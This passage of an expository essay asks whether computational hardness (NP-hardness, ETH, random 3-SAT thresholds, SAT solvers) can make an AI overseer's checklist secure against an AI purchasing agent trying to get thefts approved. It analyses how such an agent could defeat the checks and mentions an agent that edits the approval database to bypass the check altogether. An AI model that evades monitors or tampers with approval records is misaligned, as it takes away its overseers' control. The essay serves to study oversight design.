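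So nothing changed for the purchasing agent in October 2026. A checklist with 100 choices is exactly as difficult as it was before. But anyone who had argued that attacks must take exponential time *because of ETH* could suddenly no longer rely on that argument, and nothing in practice had suggested that the assumption was in doubt.

### What survives the refutation

The new algorithms do not speed up every NP-hard problem. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Translating this problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds the same obstacle in problems whose solution must form a connected network. A natural translation of connectedness uses about n log n variables for a network with n points, and the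 extra factor of log n more than cancels the saving.

The new algorithms also leave open a slightly weaker assumption than ETH, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not come close to contradicting this, since a factor of √log n is smaller than any fixed power of n. Under the hypothesis, many lower bounds based on ETH still hold with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Some hardness of approximation holds too, because even algorithms with nearly exponential time cannot always tell a satisfiable 3-SAT formula from one in which a fixed share of the clauses must fail.

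Their framework also shows how much a hardness result can weaken on its way from 3-SAT to another problem. Suppose a reduction turns a formula of size s, counting variables and clauses, into an overseer whose description has length about sᵇ. The Satisfiability Hypothesis then rules out attacks that take fewer than about 2^(L^(1/b)) steps on overseers of length L, apart from the small loss in the exponent. Take an overseer of length 10,000 and ignore constant factors:

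- If b = 1, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps.
- If b = 2, it is 2¹⁰⁰ steps.
- If b = 3, it is about three million steps, which a laptop could perform in a moment.

All three reductions would prove NP-hardness equally well. An author who bases a safety argument on such a proof should therefore report how much the reduction enlarges the instance.

### How far to trust a hardness conjecture

Like ETH, two other standard hypotheses have turned out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The 3SUM problem asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook running time of about n² was conjectured to be essentially optimal. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest distance between every two points of a network, and the conjectured optimum was about n³. The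 new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Both problems are in P, so the result does not bear directly on NP-hardness. The gain is again tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm takes half as many steps as the textbook method only once n reaches 2¹²⁵⁰.

The way the improvement spread is more relevant to oversight. Theorists had reduced 3SUM and APSP to a problem about triangles in networks, as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams observe that a reduction from A to B also gives an algorithm for A if B turns out to be easy. Once Claude had found a faster method for a version of the triangle problem, the old reductions produced faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many related problems. Overseers whose security depends on the same conjecture could fail together in the same way. If an attack is easy to check, an attacker can also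 use a reduction in practice, by translating the search for an attack into SAT, and benefit from every improvement in SAT solvers.

Expert confidence alone is hard to rely on. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow listed SETH and the unique games conjecture among the strong assumptions that nobody could be completely sure of, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon. Although the two had looked similarly plausible, AI models refuted SETH and proved the unique games conjecture a decade later.

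P versus NP remains open as of December 2026. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that none of OpenAI's results from early October brought a solution any closer. Two months later, he explained there that a proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good approach.

P ≠ NP is a much safer assumption than ETH because it is weaker. A barely subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would refute ETH, while refuting P ≠ NP would take a polynomial-time one. But the weaker assumption is also less useful to a defender, because it does not imply an exponential running time, a size at which attacks become impractical, or a prediction about any particular overseer.

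### Does complexity limit what AI can do?

Keith Adams, an engineer who helped start the AI research lab FAIR in 2013, draws a much more optimistic conclusion from complexity theory. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, objects that predictions about superintelligence rest on the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition. Hardness does have a technical definition, and it applies to every possible program, however clever. Adams infers that naturally occurring hard problems will limit AI systems, just as they limit people. He also proposes using hard problems to build "boxes that no intelligence can escape", following the example of cryptography.

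By contrast, the essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that complexity classes offer little guidance about what AI systems can do. Gwern lists ways around a hardness result, such as randomised algorithms, approximation and specialising in the inputs that occur in practice.

Adams is right that intelligence does not exempt a system from NP-hardness. If P ≠ NP, no neural network can solve every instance of 3-SAT efficiently, however much it is trained. But the same limit applies to the overseer and to anyone trying to find the overseer's weaknesses before the attacker does. The limit does not determine which side will do better on the instances that arise.

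The claim about naturally occurring problems is weaker, and Adams's own examples count against it. One is the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag with the most valuable items under a weight limit. The agent with the fake invoices solved it to within 1 per cent in a tenth of a second. Another is the travelling salesman problem, for which Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. A delivery company would gain almost nothing by closing that gap, so the hardness of finding the exact optimum hardly constrains it. The third is satisfiability, for which industry uses solvers every day.

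Deliberately constructing hard instances is better than waiting for them to turn up. Cryptographers generate them from random keys and rely on average-case hardness, which NP-hardness does not provide. Adams admits to having no formula that turns cryptography into AI safety, and the gap is substantial, because someone would have to design the oversight so that defeating it requires breaking a code. Gwern adds that strong mathematics often doesn't determine whether a real system is secure. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency planted bugs in hardware, stole keys and tapped cables instead of solving the underlying mathematical problems. An AI agent that edited the approval database would likewise avoid having to solve the hard problem.

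Some of Gwern's replies are also weaker than they seem. One is that a powerful agent can obtain thousands or millions of times more computing power. A million times more power lets an exhaustive search cover only 20 more yes/no choices in the same time, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The search of 100 choices would still take 40 million years, down from 40 trillion. If the best available attack on the overseer takes exponential time, Adams's side is right. Approximation doesn't always help either, as Max-3-SAT shows.

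Gwern makes the more serious point that a small advantage can be enough to win. Neither people nor computers can play chess perfectly, but a computer can still beat a person. Gwern estimates from ratings that a leading chess program of 2016 would take about 94 per cent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Similarly, when an attacker competes with an overseer, the side with a somewhat better heuristic can win nearly every time, even though neither can solve the general problem.

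Gwern's essay was written against the argument that AI can have only small effects. That argument needs every one of its premises, so any one of these objections is enough to defeat it, as Gwern says. A single overseer is a narrower case. Its designers can demand a perfect score, so that approximation does not help, and can choose a problem size that defeats brute force. Specialisation is harder for them to deal with. Gwern's example is Timsort, a sorting method that is fast in practice because it exploits the order already present in most lists. An attacker that knows what an overseer's checklists usually look like has the same kind of advantage, and how much it gains depends on whether those checklists are among the hard cases of the problem.

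## Where do the hard instances of an NP-hard problem lie?

To tell whether the auditors' checklists are among the hard cases, we need to know where those cases lie. Researchers have looked for them by timing solvers on randomly generated formulas. In random 3-SAT, a generator builds each clause by drawing three different variables out of n and putting a "not" in front of each with probability 1/2. The main quantity is the ratio of clauses to variables, m/n, which is 4 for a checklist with 50 choices and 200 random checks.

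### The peak in solving time

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, noted that typical instances of many NP-complete problems are easy. One of their test problems was the Hamilton circuit, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. They varied the average number of links per point and generated 20 random networks for each setting. Their search program soon ran into dead ends and stopped when there were few links, and soon found a circuit when there were many. Long searches occurred in between, where the probability that a circuit exists climbs steeply from almost 0 to almost 1. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition.

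The same pattern appeared when they coloured networks and when they solved k-SAT formulas. They attributed it to the many near-solutions that exist near the transition, which break only a few constraints but differ from one another in many places. A program that sets one variable at a time can get almost to the end of a near-solution before it finds the contradiction, and then it has to undo most of its work.

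These experiments were small. For colouring, each probability was an average over about five networks, and the researchers left out the transition region because it took too long to compute. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) then tested satisfiability on a large scale in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*. They confirmed that random formulas are often surprisingly easy, but showed that the right distribution and ratio of clauses to variables reliably produce hard ones. For random 3-SAT, difficulty peaked at a ratio of about 4.3.

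The peak also appears with later solvers. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) ran MiniSat on random formulas with 75 variables. As the ratio increased, the median number of decisions MiniSat made peaked near 4.26, and the share of satisfiable formulas fell from nearly all to nearly none. But MiniSat solved the formulas at the peak too, and the researchers used it to label every formula in their study, including some with 140 variables. A checklist of that size at the hardest ratio would not stop an attacker with a standard solver.

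All these measurements describe typical formulas, and individual formulas can differ greatly. Gent and Walsh (1996) found regions away from the transition where formulas are usually easy but sometimes extraordinarily hard. Cheeseman and colleagues had also found a family of networks some distance from the transition on which their program's running time grew exponentially.

They nevertheless conjectured that every NP-complete problem has its hard cases at such a transition, and that problems in P have no transition, or have one only at a fixed small size. The second half is wrong, because 2-SAT, where clauses have two literals, is in P and has a transition in arbitrarily large formulas. Random 2-SAT formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable at a ratio of exactly 1 clause per variable. So a phase transition alone doesn't make a problem hard.

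The 1991 experiments give reason to worry about designing a hard overseer by hand. Before searching for a colouring, the researchers simplified each network by removing parts that could not affect the answer. With three colours, for example, a point with fewer than three neighbours can be removed because it can always be coloured last. These simplifications reduced every "hard" network that the researchers had carefully constructed by hand to a trivial one.

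### Counting the plans that pass

A short calculation shows why high ratios leave no solutions. Take any one of the agent's 2ⁿ plans. A random check rejects it with probability 1/8, so it passes m independent checks with probability (7/8)ᵐ. Averages add up even when the events are related, so the expected number of passing plans is

E = 2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ

The probability that at least one plan passes can't be larger than E, a fact known as Markov's inequality. With 50 choices, the numbers are:

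| Random checks | Ratio | Expected number of passing plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2 | 1.8 billion |
| 150 | 3 | 2.3 million |
| 200 | 4 | 2,800 |
| 250 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 6 | 0.005 |
| 350 | 7 | 0.000006 |

E drops below 1 when m/n exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), which is about 5.19. At any fixed ratio above that, E shrinks exponentially as n grows, so almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. This is proven without any assumption about whether P equals NP.

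With 300 random checks, the chance that even one of the million billion thefts would pass is at most 0.5 per cent. If none would pass, an attacker could not find one that does, even with unlimited computing power. About 17 more checks reduce the bound tenfold.

This is a much better defence than hardness. With 50 choices, the peak in difficulty is at roughly 215 checks. A company that relied on hardness would have to keep its checklist near that number and hope that the agent could not find the few plans that pass. If it wrote 85 more checks, there would probably be no such plans.

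The calculation depends on the company accepting only plans that pass all 300 checks. If it also accepts plans that fail up to 3 checks, the expected number of acceptable thefts rises from 0.005 to about 63.

It also depends on the checks being independent. If half of the 300 checks repeat the other half, the company has only 150 distinct checks, and 2.3 million plans are expected to pass. If answering "no" to everything passes every check, as in the earlier example, more checks of the same kind don't help.

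The most serious difficulty is that honest purchases have to pass too. A random check would reject one honest purchase in eight, and 300 of them would reject almost all. The auditors therefore need checks that reject thefts but not honest purchases, and each such check may catch much less than an eighth of the thefts. If each one independently caught 1 per cent of the thefts, the auditors would need about 3,450 checks to bring the expected number of thefts that pass them all below one.

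### Where exactly is the threshold?

Solvers have the most trouble near 4.27 clauses per variable, but the counting argument only shows that solutions disappear above 5.19. Between these ratios, the average number of solutions is misleading because a tiny fraction of formulas have so many that they raise the average. With 1,000 variables and a ratio of 4.5, the expected number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰, although almost all such formulas have none.

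Closing this gap has taken decades. In *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, Vorobyev (2026) gives the history of the bounds and nearly closes the gap from above, with a proof checked in Lean.

| Ratio in random 3-SAT | What happens in large formulas | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 3.52 | almost all are satisfiable | proved, by analysing algorithms that find solutions |
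| about 4.267 | satisfiability collapses | predicted by a method from statistical physics, and consistent with experiments |
| above 4.268 | almost all are unsatisfiable | proved by Vorobyev |
| above 5.19 | almost all are unsatisfiable | proved, by counting solutions |

Ehud Friedgut proved that random formulas abruptly stop being satisfiable as the ratio of clauses to variables rises, but he left open whether the ratio at which this happens keeps changing as formulas get larger. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) proved that for k-SAT with large enough k, this ratio converges to a single threshold, exactly where physicists had predicted. The proof does not cover k = 3.

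Gamarnik (2026) reports in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* that Carenini proved in 2026 that a fixed threshold exists for every k from 3 upwards, and that OpenAI's model found another proof shortly afterwards. For 3-SAT, the threshold lies between 3.52 and 4.268, but its predicted value of 4.267 has not been proved.

OpenAI's proof, which Gamarnik rewrote for human readers, helps explain why the collapse is so abrupt. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every satisfying assignment. In the purchasing example, x₇ is frozen if every plan that passes uses a new supplier. A new check eliminates the last passing plans only if all three of its literals contradict frozen variables. If f of the n variables are frozen, a random check does this with probability (f/2n)³, in a version of the model that lets a variable appear twice in a clause. That is one check in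 a thousand when 10 of 50 choices are frozen, and one in eight when all 50 are.

A formula with a large share of frozen variables therefore stays satisfiable for only a few more clauses. The proof uses this to show that the number of frozen variables, averaged over the whole process of adding clauses, is at most about the cube root of n. So the number of clauses needed to make a formula unsatisfiable varies by at most about n^(5/6), which is small compared with n. Comparing one large formula with two smaller ones then shows that the ratio converges as n grows.

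### Searching just below the threshold

Just below the threshold, there are still solutions for an attacker to find. The difficulty of finding them seems to depend on how they are arranged. As the ratio rises, the solutions break up into clusters. Changing a few variables at a time is enough to move within a cluster, but reaching another cluster requires changing many at once.

The effect is clearest for long clauses. In k-SAT with large k, solutions exist up to a ratio of clauses to variables of about 2ᵏ ln 2, but the best polynomial-time algorithm with a proof of success works only up to about 2ᵏ ln k / k. For k = 20, these ratios are roughly 727,000 and 157,000. *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* (2023) notes that clustering begins near the ratio where the known algorithms stop working, but that the work that discovered this did not prove the problem becomes hard there.

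Some methods work despite clustering. *Survey propagation*, by Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina, describes an algorithm that takes the clusters into account. Clauses and variables repeatedly exchange numerical messages, which estimate in how many clusters a clause forces a variable to take a particular value. The algorithm fixes the variables that lean most strongly toward one value, simplifies the formula and repeats, and an ordinary heuristic solves whatever is left. According to *A New Look at Survey Propagation and its Generalizations*, it works on very large formulas very close to the threshold, where local search methods such as WSAT typically fail. This result is empirical, and nobody fully understands why the method does so well.

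A defender who had tested a random checklist against WSAT would have thought it much safer than it was. Survey propagation improved on WSAT by choosing better which variables to fix first, which didn't require a breakthrough on P versus NP.

There are also theorems about which methods must fail. They use the overlap gap property, which in its simplest form means that any two solutions are either close together or far apart, never a medium distance from each other. It defeats stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. The argument goes roughly like this:

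1. Take two unrelated random formulas and turn one into the other by replacing one clause at a time.
2. Run the algorithm on every formula along the way. Because it is stable, each output differs from the previous one in only a few variables.
3. The first and last outputs belong to unrelated formulas, so they are far apart. Some output in between must therefore be a medium distance from the first.
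4. If a suitable version of the gap holds for all the formulas along the way, no two of their solutions are at that distance. So the algorithm must have failed on at least one of them.

*Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (2025) lists the methods to which researchers have applied such arguments in various random problems: local algorithms, low-degree polynomials, approximate message passing, shallow Boolean circuits, gradient descent, and a noisy form of gradient descent called Langevin dynamics.

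For random k-SAT with large k, the simple gap between pairs of solutions appears at about half the satisfiability threshold, far above the ratio where the algorithms stop finding solutions. In *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, Bresler and Huang (2021) considered patterns among several solutions instead of two, and proved that low-degree polynomials start to fail at a ratio within a constant factor of the best algorithm's limit. *Contested Cluster Selectors* (2026) explains that their theorem also covers local algorithms and versions of survey propagation that exchange messages for a limited number of rounds.

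An overlap gap alone doesn't prove that a problem is hard. If each clause requires an odd number of its literals to be true, instead of at least one, the solutions also form clusters, but the clauses are linear equations. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way of solving such equations, is not a stable algorithm, and it solves them in about n³ steps. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) points to other easy problems that have an overlap gap.

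The theorems might apply to an attacker that makes only small, smooth adjustments. They don't rule out success by one that writes and runs its own programs, since a program can perform elimination or a long backtracking search. They also describe formulas as n grows without limit, so they give no guarantee for 50 or 100 choices.

### Proving that nothing passes

Above the threshold, the attacker almost certainly has no solution to find, but the defender may want proof that none exists. Proving that a formula has no solution is called refutation, which is a different task from finding a solution when one exists.

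In experiments, refutation gets easier as the ratio of clauses to variables rises, because a solver runs into contradictions sooner. But at any fixed ratio, the time can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that, however large the fixed ratio, no polynomial-time algorithm refutes most random 3-SAT formulas without ever wrongly refuting a satisfiable one. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis do not contradict this conjecture, because they take more than polynomial time.

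Known efficient methods need far more clauses than the threshold. According to *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (2021), they require about n^1.5, while short proofs of unsatisfiability are known to exist from about n^1.4, though nobody knows how to find them efficiently. For 10,000 variables, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

- from about 42,700 clauses, a formula almost certainly has no solution;
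- from about 400,000, it almost certainly has a short proof of this;
- from about 1,000,000, a known polynomial-time algorithm can find a proof.

Feige's conjecture is open in general but has been proved for some kinds of algorithm. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) proves it for statistical algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the clauses. *Extended Formulation Lower Bounds for Refuting Random CSPs* (2019) describes similar limits for sum-of-squares methods, a powerful family that looks for algebraic proofs. However, *Average-Case Complexity* notes that there is no evidence that random 3-SAT is complete for average-case NP, which would make it as hard as any problem of that kind. The conjecture is therefore a separate assumption that is not known to follow from the hardness of other average-case NP problems.

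This hardness works against the overseer. An auditor who wants to certify that a large checklist has no gaps must prove that no solution exists, which an attacker never has to do. If the checks really are random and independent, the auditor can rely on the expected number of solutions and skip the proof. If they are not, that number no longer applies, and the auditor has to examine the actual checklist.

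### Language models on random 3-SAT

Researchers also use random 3-SAT to test whether language models reason or rely on superficial patterns. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) introduced the idea. Its later version, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), tested five models on about 5,000 formulas. Some prompts presented the formula as a restaurant order that had to satisfy every guest. Four of the models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, had high accuracy in the easy regions, but their accuracy fell to about 10 per cent near the threshold.

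DeepSeek R1, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, did better on the hard formulas than the other models did on the easy ones. Its written reasoning resembled the steps of a simple solver. It set a variable, worked out the consequences, and backtracked after a contradiction. It also made careless mistakes, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses, and often stopped before trying every branch. The formulas had at most 10 variables, so a program could have tried every assignment, at most 1,024 of them, in an instant.

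Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas. At 75 variables, most models called nearly every formula satisfiable. They scored close to 100 per cent at a ratio of 3.5 and close to zero from 5.0 upwards, where almost every formula is unsatisfiable. Their accuracy followed the share of formulas that were satisfiable and did not dip at the threshold. GPT-5 did call fewer formulas satisfiable as the ratio rose, but this decline was much more gradual than the decline in formulas that were actually satisfiable.

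Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with an almost identical satisfiable one and gave credit only if a model judged both correctly, so that always giving the same answer would earn nothing. Random guessing would score 0.25. GPT-5 scored 0.79 on formulas with 25 variables and 0.35 on those with 50, though only about a fifth of the 50-variable runs finished within the time limit.

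These results are better evidence of how well models work through a formula in text than of what an AI attacker could do. The strongest model in the study, GPT-5, dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. More importantly, an agent that can run code can pass the formula to MiniSat, the solver both teams used to find the right answers, instead of doing the search itself.

### Attacks are not random formulas

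Random formulas are useful to theorists because their only regularities are the ones the generator puts in. That also makes them an unusually bad target for a learned heuristic. An attacker can improve its search in general by practicing on them, but it won't find additional patterns to exploit.

Auditors have habits, so their checks aren't random. The ratio of checks to choices is therefore a poor guide to how hard their checklist is to solve, and the random-formula threshold of 4.27 has no special meaning for it. Structure can make a formula much easier or much harder than a random one of the same size, and it makes many of the industrial formulas that solvers handle every day much easier. A company with 300 overlapping checks on 50 choices has a ratio of 6, well above the threshold, but may still let through a theft that an attacker can find on the first try.

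## Why can solvers handle very large structured instances?

Engineers routinely use SAT solvers on formulas far larger than the purchasing checklist. Williams, Gomes and Selman wrote in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (2003) that the best solvers could handle planning and hardware formulas with up to a million variables and five million clauses. By 2021, when Li, Chung and colleagues published *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, solvers easily handled industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses. Random formulas near the 3-SAT threshold become impractical to solve at a tiny fraction of that size.

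Many industrial formulas come from bounded model checking, which engineers use to find faults in circuits by checking whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state within K steps. The formula contains one copy of the circuit's rules for each step. A satisfying assignment is a sequence of inputs that triggers the fault, so the engineers are in effect using the solver to attack their own design. If one copy has 10,000 variables, a formula for 100 steps has about a million.

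### Learning from a dead end

Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Whenever the solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination.

Suppose the purchasing agent has seven yes/no choices: use a new supplier (n), pay in dollars (d), file a bank form (b), mark the order urgent (u), split the payment (s), get a second signature (m) and wait a week (w). The company has five checks:

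- (¬d ∨ b): a dollar payment needs a bank form.
- (¬u ∨ s): an urgent order needs a split payment.
- (¬n ∨ ¬s ∨ m): a new supplier with a split payment needs a second signature.
- (¬m ∨ w): a second signature takes a week.
- (¬u ∨ ¬w): an urgent order can't wait a week.

The solver might proceed like this:

1. **Decide.** It sets n to yes. No check forces anything else yet.
2. **Decide and propagate.** It sets d to yes. The first check now leaves only one option for b, so the solver sets b to yes. Solvers call this forced step unit propagation.
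3. **Find the conflict.** It sets u to yes. Propagation makes s yes and w no, and then makes m yes because of the new supplier and the split payment. But a second signature takes a week, and w is already no.
4. **Learn a clause.** The solver traces the contradiction backwards. It came from m and w, m came from n and s, and both s and w came from u. So n and u are enough to cause it, and the solver adds the clause (¬n ∨ ¬u).
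5. **Jump back.** It returns to the point just after it set n, discarding its choices about u and d. The new clause immediately forces u to be no.

The solver can then set "pay in dollars" and "file the form" to yes and everything else to no, which passes all five checks. The learned clause rules out 32 of the 128 possible plans. Without it, the solver could reach the same contradiction if it later tried paying in euros.

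Clause learning makes a large difference on real circuits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, generated formulas for 766 circuits, covering up to 100 steps each. Running time grew linearly with formula size for 333 of the circuits with a CDCL solver, but for only 169 with an older type of solver that backtracks without learning.

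### Results from the SAT Competition

The SAT Competition compares solvers on a new selection of formulas each year. In 2025 it used 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds (about 83 minutes) for each. The best of the 26 sequential solvers solved 327 and the runner-up solved 321, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* by Codel, Fazekas and colleagues. Language models have since produced solvers that beat both on the same formulas, as Yu, Liang and colleagues found in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025).

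In 2026, the sequential winner solved 276 formulas under the same time limit, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that took part. The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* called for 300 to 600 formulas, so the winner solved between 46 and 92 per cent. The formulas were different, so the lower count doesn't mean that solvers got worse. The organisers also look for challenging formulas, so the unsolved share can't be used to estimate how often solvers fail in industry.

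More hardware did not help much with the hardest formulas. SAtRes entered the same solver in two tracks in 2026. It solved 300 formulas on 32 processor cores with 1,000 seconds per formula. On 800 cores with 200 seconds per formula, it had five times as much total processor time available and solved 301.

The failures span more than one year. In *SAT-ACT* (2026), the widely used solver CaDiCaL solved 768 (64 per cent) of the 1,200 main-track formulas from 2023 to 2025.

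### Backdoors, heavy tails and restarts

Williams and colleagues proposed that large practical formulas are easy because they have small *backdoors*. A backdoor is a set of variables whose correct values let a fast simplification procedure, such as unit propagation, find the rest of the solution. In a *strong backdoor*, whatever values the variables are given, the procedure either finds a solution or shows that none exists with those values.

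One logistics formula had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of only 12. Given those 12, a solver would have to try at most 2¹² = 4,096 settings. But there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, so trying every set is infeasible. Williams and colleagues proved that a solver can still finish in polynomial time if the backdoor grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of variables, and if the solver restarts when a run goes badly and has a good enough heuristic for choosing variables.

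Backdoors could also explain why the running times of randomised solvers are often heavy-tailed, meaning that most runs on a formula are short but a few are extremely long. A run finishes quickly if it happens to set the backdoor variables early, but takes far longer if it makes a bad choice first and searches a huge space before undoing it. If one run in ten finishes within a second and the others take days, a solver that restarts every second needs about ten seconds on average. CDCL solvers also keep learned clauses when they restart, so even the abandoned runs can help.

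Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) tested restarts on 2,145 formulas from a program that searches software for bugs in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*. The solver took 18.1 seconds on average without restarts, 8.6 with a standard schedule and 6.1 when it restarted after every conflict. They didn't expect constant restarts to be best for every kind of formula. Restarts only help if some runs are short, and don't explain why industrial formulas have short runs.

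### Can anyone predict which formulas are easy?

Two other explanations treat the formula as a network in which two variables are linked if they appear in the same clause. Treewidth measures how far this network is from being a tree. If the treewidth is small, dynamic programming can solve the formula piece by piece, in time that grows linearly with the formula's length. Community structure means that the variables form clusters, with many links inside each cluster and few between them. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found very clear clusters in industrial formulas and none in random ones.

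Zulkoski and colleagues tested how well these properties predict running time on about 7,000 formulas. The table gives the share of the variation in log running time that their statistical models accounted for. Each model except the last also included the numbers of variables and clauses.

| Property measured | Formulas from many applications | Formulas from one bug-finding program |
| --- | --- | --- |
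| Size alone | 3% | 84% |
| Backdoors | 4% | 54% |
| Treewidth | 5% | 91% |
| Communities | 6% | 86% |
| Backdoors for a solver that learns and restarts | 14% | 87% |
| Frozen variables | 18% | 39% |
| Best combination of five measurements | 29% | 93% |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because some properties were too hard to compute for every formula. The difference between the columns is much larger. The number of variables and clauses predicted most of the variation when all the formulas came from one program, but across many applications even the best combination of properties predicted less than half of it.

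Li and colleagues got better results by looking for clusters within clusters. Their model accounted for 83 per cent of the variation across a mixed set of 1,880 formulas, but only 48 per cent for those from cryptography. They left out formulas that the solver finished immediately or failed to finish in 5,000 seconds, so the model was not tested on the extremes. In artificial formulas they generated, small changes in structure could have a huge effect on solving time. Increasing the smallest clusters from 15 variables to 20 raised it from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000.

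None of these properties guarantees that a formula is easy for a CDCL solver. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proved that satisfiability is still NP-hard for formulas with good community structure. For example, a hard formula combined with thousands of small, unconnected easy ones has good community structure, but solving the combined formula still requires solving the hard part. A formula also doesn't need small treewidth to be easy, since many industrial formulas have large treewidth and are easy anyway.

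The circuits that Zhang, Xia and colleagues studied make prediction look even harder. Running time grew linearly for 333 circuits, at a faster polynomial rate for 268 and exponentially for 148, while 17 had too little data to classify. These labels describe the best-fitting curve over the sizes tested, not a proven growth rate. Growth varied this much even though all the formulas came from the same benchmark collection and generating tool, and neither treewidth, community structure nor the ratio of clauses to variables separated the linear cases from the exponential ones. For one circuit, running time grew exponentially when the number of steps was odd and linearly when it was even.

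In *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) suggest a newer explanation, that a solver can work through a formula in chunks, keeping only a short summary of what each chunk implies for the next. They call such a sequence of summaries a *proofdoor*. They prove that an unsatisfiable formula with small enough summaries and simple enough chunks has a short proof of unsatisfiability, which an idealised CDCL solver can find efficiently.

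Zhang, Xia and colleagues then looked for this pattern in real solver runs. They could compute the strongest possible summaries for 60 circuits with linear growth, and in 41 of them the solver had derived the summaries' content in the expected order. The same happened for 3 of 28 circuits with exponential growth, but 24 of the other 25 ran out of time before the test finished. Computing small proofdoors is itself NP-hard, so they are more useful for explaining a result afterwards than for predicting it.

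The researchers also shuffled the order of the clauses and literals in the easy formulas and occasionally swapped the meaning of "true" and "false" for a variable. These changes left the logical problem the same, but the solver took more than eight times as long on average. It had apparently benefited from the order in which engineers wrote the rules.

### Small formulas that defeat solvers

Suppose an agent has to get 21 payments approved by 20 managers, and each manager may approve at most one. This is impossible because there are more payments than managers. Complexity theorists call this the pigeonhole problem, where the payments are pigeons and the managers are holes. As a formula, it has only 21 × 20 = 420 variables, one for each pairing of a payment with a manager.

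A CDCL solver derives new clauses by resolution, which combines (A ∨ x) and (B ∨ ¬x) into (A ∨ B). In the earlier example, three such steps produced (¬n ∨ ¬u). The solver can't use a counting argument directly. When it finds that a formula has no solution, its derivations form a resolution proof, and theorists have proved that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole problem is exponentially long in the number of holes. As Singh and colleagues explain, a lower bound on proof length is also a lower bound on the solver's running time. This bound holds whichever variables the solver branches on and whenever it restarts, and it doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

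The barrier comes from resolution, though, rather than from the problem itself. Because all the managers are interchangeable, a plain CDCL solver repeats the same failed search with different managers. Symmetry-breaking tools add clauses that rule out such repetitions. The winning sequential solver of 2026 combined one of these tools, Satsuma, with the CDCL solver Kissat.

Pigeonhole formulas also have no solution, so they are mainly a problem for an auditor who wants proof that nothing passes. An attacker can encounter one inside a larger formula if an early choice leaves it with 21 payments and 20 managers, but it can abandon that choice without proving that no solution follows from it.

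Formulas that encode well-designed ciphers are hard for solvers even when a solution exists. Suppose the task is to find a 128-bit key from a message and its encrypted version. Once all the key bits have values, unit propagation can calculate every other variable, so the key is a strong backdoor of 128 variables. Those variables may be a tiny share of the formula, but they have 2¹²⁸ possible settings, which would take about 10²² years to try at a billion a second. A good cipher also mixes the key bits so thoroughly that a wrong guess for some of them rarely produces a contradiction until most of the others have values too, which leaves the solver little to learn from. Li and colleagues, whose cryptographic formulas included attempts to reverse the hash functions SHA-1 and SHA-256, wrote that no experiments had yet made clear why such formulas are hard for solvers.

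A formula with a million variables can be trivial to solve. If its clauses are (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), (¬x₂ ∨ x₃) and so on, setting x₁ to true forces the other 999,999 variables to be true. Difficulty depends much less on the number of variables than on how many the solver has to guess and how much it learns from a wrong guess.

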